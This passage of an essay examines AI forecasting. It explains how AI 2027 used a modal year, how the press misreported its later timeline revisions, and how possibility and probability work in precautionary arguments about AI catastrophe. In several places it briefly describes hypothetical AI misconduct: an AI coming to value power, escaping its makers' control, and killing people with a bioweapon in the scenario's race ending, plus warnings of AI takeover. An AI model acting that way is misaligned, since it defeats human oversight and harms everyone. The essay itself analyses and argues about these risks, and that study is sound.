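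By February 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, partly because Lifland and a colleague had persuaded him that progress would be slower. The story stayed in 2027, so it changed from a median scenario to a modal one. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the date stayed because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it "would be annoying". Lifland also remembers that moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

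When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The other authors' medians were also later than Kokotajlo's. Lifland says basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

The foreword called the story "our best guess", while Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly. Both descriptions can be true. In the invented table, 2027 is the most likely single year for the milestone, even though the chance that it will arrive by then is only 20%.

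### Too many quiet months

An author who wanted the most likely story might write down the likeliest development for each month and string them together. Lifland pointed out on the podcast why this goes wrong. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. "Nothing extraordinary" is then the likeliest entry every month, at 97%. But if the months are independent, the chance of three years without anything extraordinary is only:

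0.97³⁶ ≈ 33%

The quiet story, with no extraordinary events, is still far more likely than any other single story. A story whose only extraordinary event comes in the fourteenth month has about a 1% chance. But there are 36 stories with one such month, and together they have a 37% chance, so the most likely number of extraordinary events is one.

Lifland and his co-authors tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail, without making it too normal. He thinks they probably should have included more strange events. Critics could easily have attacked any one of these as very unlikely, and they would have been right, but leaving them all out would have made the story a worse guide to how eventful the period was likely to be.

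The authors mostly wrote what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI would turn against its makers and how far the government would get involved. They could do little to keep the details likely, since every added detail lowers a storyline's probability. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and picked the most likely one, in which the AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

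The authors' word "modal" therefore describes only part of the scenario. In a comment thread, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of them explained that the word referred only to the most likely year for a "superhuman coder". For choices that aren't numbers, the most likely option depends on how the author defines the categories, just as the top row of the minister's tree did. Such options also have no median, because nobody can put them in order.

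### Why there are two endings

Near the end of 2027, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow AI development. In the "race" ending, development continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and it works.

The authors thought the race ending was more likely and wrote it first. According to the foreword, they added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Lifland said on the podcast that they also wanted to see which decisions would separate success from failure, and that they worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

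The hopeful ending is best read as a conditional claim about what success might look like. It requires a good deal of luck, because the company gains only a few months to make the AI safe. The writers tried to give people much longer, but couldn't find a version with realistic international politics. Their failure is useful evidence, but only about what a handful of people could imagine.

The two endings show readers that the authors were unsure how the story would end. But both follow the same events up to the vote, so both depend on AI becoming superhuman in 2027. A reader could finish both without learning that Kokotajlo and Lifland had median forecasts later than 2027. A second story starting in 2031 would have shown the uncertainty about timing much better, though it would have meant writing most of the scenario again.

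### What the newspapers compared

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The Guardian reported the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc under "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline".

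Inc's headline misreported the story. Humanity dies in only one of the endings, and that happens in 2030. The AI Futures Project also objected to a subtler mistake. It said the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old *mode* with new figures based on *medians*. If the expert in the invented table gave the mode, 2027, in April and the median, 2030, in January, they would seem to have pushed the milestone back three years even though none of their probabilities had changed.

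Kokotajlo did push back his forecast, but by less than this comparison implied. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Counting from the scenario's 2027 would make the delay look like three and a half.

The articles also treated the results on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when the site was using Lifland's estimates by default. The results were not exactly medians either, because the site set every input to its median and reported the resulting date, which can be very different from the median date. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Setting each stage to its median of one year gives a total of two years, but there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year, so the median for the whole project is eleven years.

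The group accepted some of the blame, since it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It later changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates. The newspapers were also right that the forecasts had moved to later dates.

### The dates since then

They soon moved back. These are the two authors' medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
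| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row follows from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than the authors expected.

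In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved its dates slightly earlier again and that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

The update also made the forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as was technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Some members of the group had already been assuming this, but the group had not been clear about it. Forecasts made before August may therefore not be directly comparable with later ones. If governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to check the later forecasts.

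The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

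Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the use of AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. That speed-up had come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

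Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that the model was wrong, but could not say confidently why. Their new forecast also rests on several simple extrapolations of recent trends, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Still, their forecast moved a long way in three months and could easily move again.

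The summary line of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, introduced a new misreading by putting the new forecast five months earlier than the previous one. Five months was the new forecast's lead over the scenario, while Kokotajlo's median had moved by at least a year. The article explained this correctly, so only people who read just the summary would have been misled.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the "baseline scenario rather than a possibility", and argued that a good plan must also work if superintelligence takes longer.

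### Whether the title misleads

Critics think readers will take the title *AI 2027* to mean that its authors expect superhuman AI in that year. The authors did little to correct this impression in the foreword, where they called the story a best guess and wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy". They answer that they never claimed to be confident about 2027. Kokotajlo wrote in the launch post that the team was "highly uncertain, of course", and Alexander subtitled the blog post about the scenario "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

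The authors are right about what they said. They can also fairly argue that a story with dates has to be set in some year, and any other year would probably have been wrong too. In the invented table, a story set in the median year would have been half as likely to get the year right.

But the critics are right about the title, because far more people see a title than a launch post. The authors seem to have accepted part of this criticism. In November 2025 they added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. The newspaper articles that came out later still compared the wrong numbers, so a note in the foreword evidently isn't enough. A subtitle such as "Our most likely year, but probably later" would have been harder to miss, and Kokotajlo could have written it truthfully in April 2025.

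If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, that would be good evidence for Kokotajlo over forecasters who had given that year almost no chance. The title "AI 2027" could still have given readers the wrong idea of what he and his coauthors believed in 2025.

### A plan with a date in its title

*AI 2040* describes a plan that the AI Futures Project thinks should happen and considers "plausible enough to aim for". In the story, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because the title resembles that of *AI 2027*, someone who saw only the two titles might think the group had moved its forecast back by 13 years.

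A low probability is a weak objection to a scenario that recommends a plan. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of adopting the plan, and the plan has a 60% chance of working if they do. The scenario then has only a 3% chance of coming true, but a minister deciding whether to adopt the plan should care about the 60% and about how well the alternatives would work.

The 5% matters more to someone deciding which plan to campaign for. If a weaker plan had a 50% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of then working, its overall chance of success would be 10%, more than three times that of the stronger plan. One reader of the announcement raised a similar doubt, saying that the plan seemed to assume political leaders would see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, and that most politicians would find that idea absurd.

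*AI 2040* also contains an ordinary forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. If the group's November forecasts are right, superintelligence could come sooner, leaving governments less time to act than they have in the story. A recommendation can therefore go out of date when a forecast changes, even if the goals behind it stay the same.

### Sets without likelihoods

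The UK government's five futures give no mode or median that could be confused with each other, and no single date that could be quoted as the official prediction. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took a similar approach with its five "plausible" futures. Its team started from 25 factors that could shape AI, much as the IPCC and Shell start from factors in their own fields, and stopped adding new developments in April 2025.

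Scenario sets without probabilities are harder to misquote, but they are also harder to update. AI takes off in one of the British government's scenarios. A minister who read the set in June and the new forecasts in November might reasonably ask whether officials now think that future is more likely. The set contains no earlier figure to compare with a new one, so nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have changed their minds. The numbers in *AI 2027* have needed repeated explanation, but anyone can see when they changed, by how much and why.

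## Possibility and probability in arguments for urgency about AI catastrophe

The Government Office for Science did not assign likelihoods to its five AI futures but still concluded from them that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". A minister who reads this has to decide how much to spend on preventing those harms without knowing whether the chance of them is 20% or one in a million.

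Her advisers could urge her to act by arguing that the catastrophe is possible and too terrible to risk, or by estimating its probability and showing that prevention is worth the cost.

### Two ways to argue for acting now

A possibilistic argument acts on what could happen without saying how likely it is. For AI it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe soon.
2. Nobody could undo the catastrophe afterwards.
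3. Preparing for it would cost little compared with suffering it.
4. So governments should prepare now.

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon has argued this way about the climate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, she compared two mistakes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions they turn out not to need. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the Earth becomes barely habitable. McKinnon thinks justice requires the precautions even though nobody can say how probable the nightmare is, because we shouldn't impose conditions on later generations that we couldn't accept ourselves.

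A probabilistic argument needs more information:

1. Without action, the catastrophe has a probability *p*.
2. Action would remove a share *r* of that probability.
3. The catastrophe would cost *L*, and the action costs *C*.
4. So governments should act if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*.

Suppose an emergency team costs 1, the catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the team would cut the risk by a tenth. The break-even probability is then:

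p* = 1 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 1%

Real estimates fall on both sides of 1%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that, in the 2022 tournament on human extinction, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The team's expected benefit is three times its cost if they use the experts' median, but only 0.38 times its cost if they use the superforecasters', in which case the team would keep the money.

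The assumption that the team would remove a tenth of the risk matters as much as the probability. If the team removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 10%, and the median expert would also reject the proposal. If the team removed three-tenths, the break-even probability would be about 0.33%, and the median superforecaster would narrowly accept the proposal.

### Who argues which way

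The AI Futures Project wrote in January 2026 that AGI and superintelligence "might be built soon" and that people should therefore prepare, while stressing that it was highly uncertain about the date. This is a possibilistic argument, although the group also publishes probabilities for when AI will reach various milestones. To make the argument probabilistic, a minister would need, besides these probabilities, estimates of the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe and of how much her preparations would reduce that chance.

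Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. If "plausible" means only that something could happen and deserves attention, "strikingly" presumably means either that the evidence is strong or that the chance is high. Many readers will assume it means the chance is high.

The British government's scenarios do not take the argument as far. They present existential harm as a possibility for officials to test policies against, and the document opens with a disclaimer that it is not a statement of policy.

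Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not need a possibilistic argument. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they are nearly certain that superintelligence developed with anything like current methods would kill everyone. That near-certainty is conditional on someone building it. A reader who fully agreed with them, but thought there was a 30% chance that anyone would build such a system in the next ten years, would put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at about 30%.

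In 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, without giving a numerical probability. Some people might call a 10% chance of catastrophe a high risk, while others might reserve the phrase for 50%. Either probability would justify the emergency team, but the two could lead to different decisions about more drastic measures.

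### Too many disasters

The possibilistic argument applies equally to threats other than AI. An alien invasion could also happen soon and be irreversible, and a modest planetary defence would cost little compared with losing the planet. Suppose there are 2,000 conceivable disasters that would each cost 1,000 units, and preparing for each one costs 1 unit. A government that accepted the argument every time would spend 2,000 units, twice what any one of the disasters would cost.

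The premise about cost is the weak one. Preparing does cost little compared with the catastrophe, but comparing 1 with 1,000 ignores the fact that the government pays for preparation whatever happens and suffers the catastrophe only if it occurs.

Precautions can also cause disasters. A strong precautionary principle requires regulating every possible risk, however speculative the evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a principle forbids both acting and not acting, because either could create risks. Halting AI development could delay a drug that would have stopped a pandemic, or let a less careful country build superintelligence first. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely.

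Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacked a principle hardly anyone holds. Most versions cover only severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of waiting are seldom equal. Regulators who waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease allowed a great deal of harm, whereas acting early would presumably have done much less. This reply is fair in general, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether acting or waiting is more dangerous.

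Naming an opposite disaster doesn't settle the matter either. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) treats such exchanges as weak and preliminary, because each side has mentioned only some of the possible effects. They are useful mainly as a step towards a fuller comparison.

### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when worst-case reasoning is sensible. He started from the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule ignores how likely each outcome is.

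According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner drew on John Rawls and would use the rule only under four conditions:

- Decision makers can't know the likelihoods, or know them very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

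Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. The last condition keeps out alien invasions, and the second keeps out precautions that sacrifice a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI, but they in effect argue that the first of Gardiner's conditions holds. If nobody can estimate the risk, that is a reason to consider his rule, which favours caution when the other conditions also hold. Extinction clearly meets the third condition.

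The second condition is harder to meet. Few people would miss the money spent on an emergency team, but a long halt to AI would mean giving up a lot. The Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. The condition could still be met on the economist Jonathan Aldred's interpretation, if no amount of growth could make up for extinction. But growth also pays for hospitals, so giving it up would put lives at risk too.

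A further problem affects the emergency team more than the halt. The team removes only a tenth of the risk, so the worst outcome is still a catastrophe, at a total cost of 1,001 with the team and 1,000 without it. A minister who looked only at the worst outcome would not fund the team. Insurance is different because it guarantees a bearable result even if the house burns down.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a similar case, in which a lake is dying and nobody is sure why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink there. If the harm to the animals counts as −5 and the death of the lake as −12, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so the worst-case rule forbids the treatment. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice.

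A minister who minimised her largest regret would treat the lake and pay for the team. Her regret would be 1 if the team proved unnecessary, and 999 if she went without a team that could have prevented the catastrophe. But she would make the same choice at any probability above zero, so under this rule she would again have to prepare for all 2,000 disasters unless something else removed most of them from the list.

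Philosophers also disagree about whether Gardiner's principle captures what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation together fit our intuitions better than any single principle. Martin Peterson went further and claimed to prove that every serious precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Critics replied that his proof assumes a complete list of outcomes and some knowledge of their relative likelihood, which people who appeal to precaution usually lack. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's results to deep uncertainty, which weakens that reply.

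### What counts as a serious possibility

Gardiner's rule still needs a test for "realistic", and the philosopher Gregor Betz has proposed a strict one. A future is possible if it is consistent with everything we know, and someone must demonstrate that consistency. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) recommends distinguishing several types of possibility. People have verified some possibilities by showing that they fit current knowledge and ruled out others by showing that they conflict with it, but many futures belong to neither group.

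A scenario's detail doesn't show that the events it describes are possible. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) argues that even the output of a sophisticated climate model doesn't establish that an outcome is possible, because every such model contains assumptions that scientists know to be false. A story about an AI takeover can likewise be internally consistent but conflict with some fact about computers or armies that its writers overlooked.

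By this standard, nobody has verified that AI could take over by 2030. But nobody has ruled it out either, and Betz warns against treating unverified futures as impossible. In 2001 the IPCC based its range for future sea levels entirely on models that left out a key process in the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range therefore omitted higher sea levels that no one had ruled out, and the IPCC later added upper limits that did not depend on the models.

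Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, thinks Betz's standard is too demanding and that climate scientists don't follow it. For example, some of them have asked whether collapsing ice cliffs could make Antarctica raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100, but they did not check the idea against everything known. On Katzav's weaker standard, a future is possible if we don't know it to be false and it fits at least approximate knowledge of the circumstances and mechanisms that would produce it.

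An AI takeover probably passes this test. The Government Office for Science cites estimates that the software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes' work in March 2024 to 12 hours' in February 2026. Developers train these systems to pursue goals, but nothing known about the training guarantees that they will pursue the intended ones. An alien invasion probably fails the test, because we know of no aliens who could carry it out.

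The standards of Betz and Katzav make the list of disasters much shorter, but nuclear war, engineered pandemics and large asteroids all remain on it. Calling each one possible doesn't help a minister decide how to divide a limited budget among them.

### Where the probability comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that probabilities can apply to unique events. They object to estimates of the probability of extinction from AI because, they argue, nobody can justify them to a sceptic, and they consider three ways someone might try.

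A forecaster could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. But the proposed comparisons for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster could instead use a theory, as astronomers do for catastrophic asteroid impacts. They can estimate the chance of one because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and government.

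That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. In the extinction tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, after months of trying to persuade other participants. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' published reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

They also argue that a forecaster can have a good record and still habitually overestimate the probability of rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

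These figures are so large partly because only one question in a hundred in their example concerns an event with a chance below 1%. Testing the forecaster on rare events alone would be much quicker. Suppose he gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and if his 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). A few hundred such questions would be enough to raise the suspicion that his estimates are too high. But this would be evidence only that he overestimates the chances of rare events in general, and his estimate for AI might still be right.

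Forecasters have a more basic answer, which is that a minister who rejects the emergency team because of its cost is acting on an implied probability, like the port choosing its sea wall. She is treating the risk as below 1%, whether or not she gives a number. Narayanan and Kapoor make such estimates themselves when they say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Their prediction concerns the same unprecedented event as the experts' 3%, and is supported by no more past cases. One reader made a similar point in the comments on their essay, asking whether uncertainty applies equally to both sides of the argument.

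The forecasters are right about this, but that doesn't make the 3% estimate any better. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask forecasters to explain their numbers, and to warn that officials turn a vague fear into a number and then back into a vague fear. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. At that probability, the emergency team would be worth 15 times its cost.

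Their argument is weaker when they suggest that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. Todd reviewed AI forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve may also underestimate the danger, although the two questions are different.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that the argument needs *p* to be the probability of catastrophe *without* the action being considered. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. The probability without action is easy to define for asteroids but not for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster who says 0.38% may be assuming that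 governments will take the precautions the minister is considering.

### From "plausible" to "likely"

Advocates of urgent action on AI can show that a catastrophe is plausible, describe it in detail, and then recommend measures that make sense only if it is likely. David Resnik, a philosopher who defends a precautionary principle, warns that we may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost certain not to happen.

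The difference between possibility and probability is easy to miss when an argument links several possibilities. AI could become superhuman soon, it could have goals its makers didn't intend, it could escape their control, and it could then kill everyone. A reader who accepts that each step is possible will probably accept that the whole sequence is possible. If each step has a 30% chance given the ones before, the sequence has a chance of about 0.8%, which is too low to justify the emergency team. If each step has a 60% chance, the sequence has a chance of about 13%.

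A vivid scenario can also make the danger seem more urgent without being evidence that it is more probable. Lifland said on AXRP that *AI 2027* reached many people for whom the danger "feels more pressing or real" as a scenario than as an abstract argument. This can be good if those people had been ignoring a real danger. But the scenario would affect them in much the same way if the danger were a tenth as likely.

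It is often readers who turn "plausible" into "likely", as the AI Futures Project found when newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction. The British government's findings could be misread in a similar way. They state that AI systems "will likely" work more autonomously by 2030, and shortly afterwards that AI "could" cause existential harm. Someone summarising them in a hurry might apply "likely" to both claims.

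Betz describes an extreme version of this mistake, in which people justify a decision by pretending that the most plausible scenario is certain. A minister who prepared only for superintelligence in 2027 would make this mistake, even if 2027 were the most likely year.

### From "uncertain" to "ignorable"

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores" and concentrate on already observable harms. Dismissing a forecast of 3% is reasonable if the reasons behind it are poor, but it leaves the minister with no forecast rather than a forecast of zero.

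Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 0.01%, another puts it at 5%, and the minister has no idea whom to believe. If she trusts them equally, her probability should be about 2.5%, which is high enough to justify funding the emergency team. It would fall below 1% only if she gave the second adviser less than about a 20% chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that these weights are guesses too, but giving the first adviser all the weight is also a guess.

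Betz gives a German example of someone choosing the convenient end of a range. In 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The economics minister concluded that the €38.3 billion the energy companies had set aside was enough, although it covered the cost in only some of the auditor's scenarios.

A danger can also seem safe to ignore because experts have refuted every proposed version of it. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating near Geneva, physicists argued that there was no consistent account of how it could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but notes that there could be an account nobody had thought of. This warning is more serious for AI, which we understand much less well than particle physics.

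Narayanan and Kapoor don't ignore the risk, but they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For that reason, they set aside the possibility that forecasters might be underestimating the danger. Their position on who has to justify a law is coherent, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

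Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the liberal principle that the state may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others. Some philosophers extend this principle to harms of unknown probability, provided they are severe and scientifically plausible. The disagreement matters a great deal for a ban on certain kinds of AI research but very little for the emergency team, which costs taxpayers money without restricting what anyone does.

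### Which policies need a probability

Whether the minister needs a good estimate of the risk depends on what she is thinking of doing. The figures in this table are invented, and the catastrophe would again cost 1,000:

| Policy | Cost, less any everyday benefits | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair weaknesses in government computers | −0.2 | 1% | None |
| Require companies to report serious AI incidents | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
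| Train an emergency team | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Halt advanced AI development for years | 100 | 50% | 20% |

The computer repairs save more than they cost even if AI never threatens anyone, so the minister can go ahead with them without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". But the number of such policies is limited, and some cost more than they seem to. Their everyday benefits must also be real, and an advocate who wants a policy for other reasons has an incentive to exaggerate them.

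A minister needs only a rough estimate of the risk to decide on incident reporting. Both medians from the extinction tournament are well above the policy's break-even probability of 0.1%, so she could reasonably accept it without deciding between them. But she might be wrong that reporting would remove 1% of the risk. If it removed only a thousandth, its break-even probability would be 1%, the same as the team's.

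To decide on the emergency team, she does have to take sides or look for a cheaper team. The halt would need a much higher probability to justify it. Even an expert who put the probability at 12%, higher than three-quarters of the experts in the tournament did, would reject the halt at these costs, while Yudkowsky and Soares would accept it if they thought anyone was at all likely to build superintelligence soon. Calling a catastrophe "plausible" can't justify a policy that costs this much, and calling the risk "high" can do so only if a probability is given.

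Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad gets a break-even probability of zero for every policy in the table, however little of the risk it removes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. The probabilistic argument then has the same fault as the possibilistic one, because every conceivable route to extinction would justify unlimited spending.

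The minister also can't tell from a probability over the whole century whether to act now. Suppose she accepts the experts' 3%, but only 0.3 percentage points of it fall in the next three years. By waiting three years to train the team, she gives up an expected benefit of 0.3 (0.003 × 0.1 × 1,000). If there is an even chance that new evidence will show by then that the team is unnecessary, waiting saves her 0.5 on average, so she should wait. But if 2 of the 3 percentage points fall in those years, she gives up an expected benefit of 2 by waiting, so she should start at once.

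This assumes that a team trained later would work just as well, which is doubtful if training takes years. But it means two people who fully agree on the danger of AI over the century can still disagree about its urgency. For a minister deciding whether to act this year, the three years in Christiano's warning matter as much as the "high risk".
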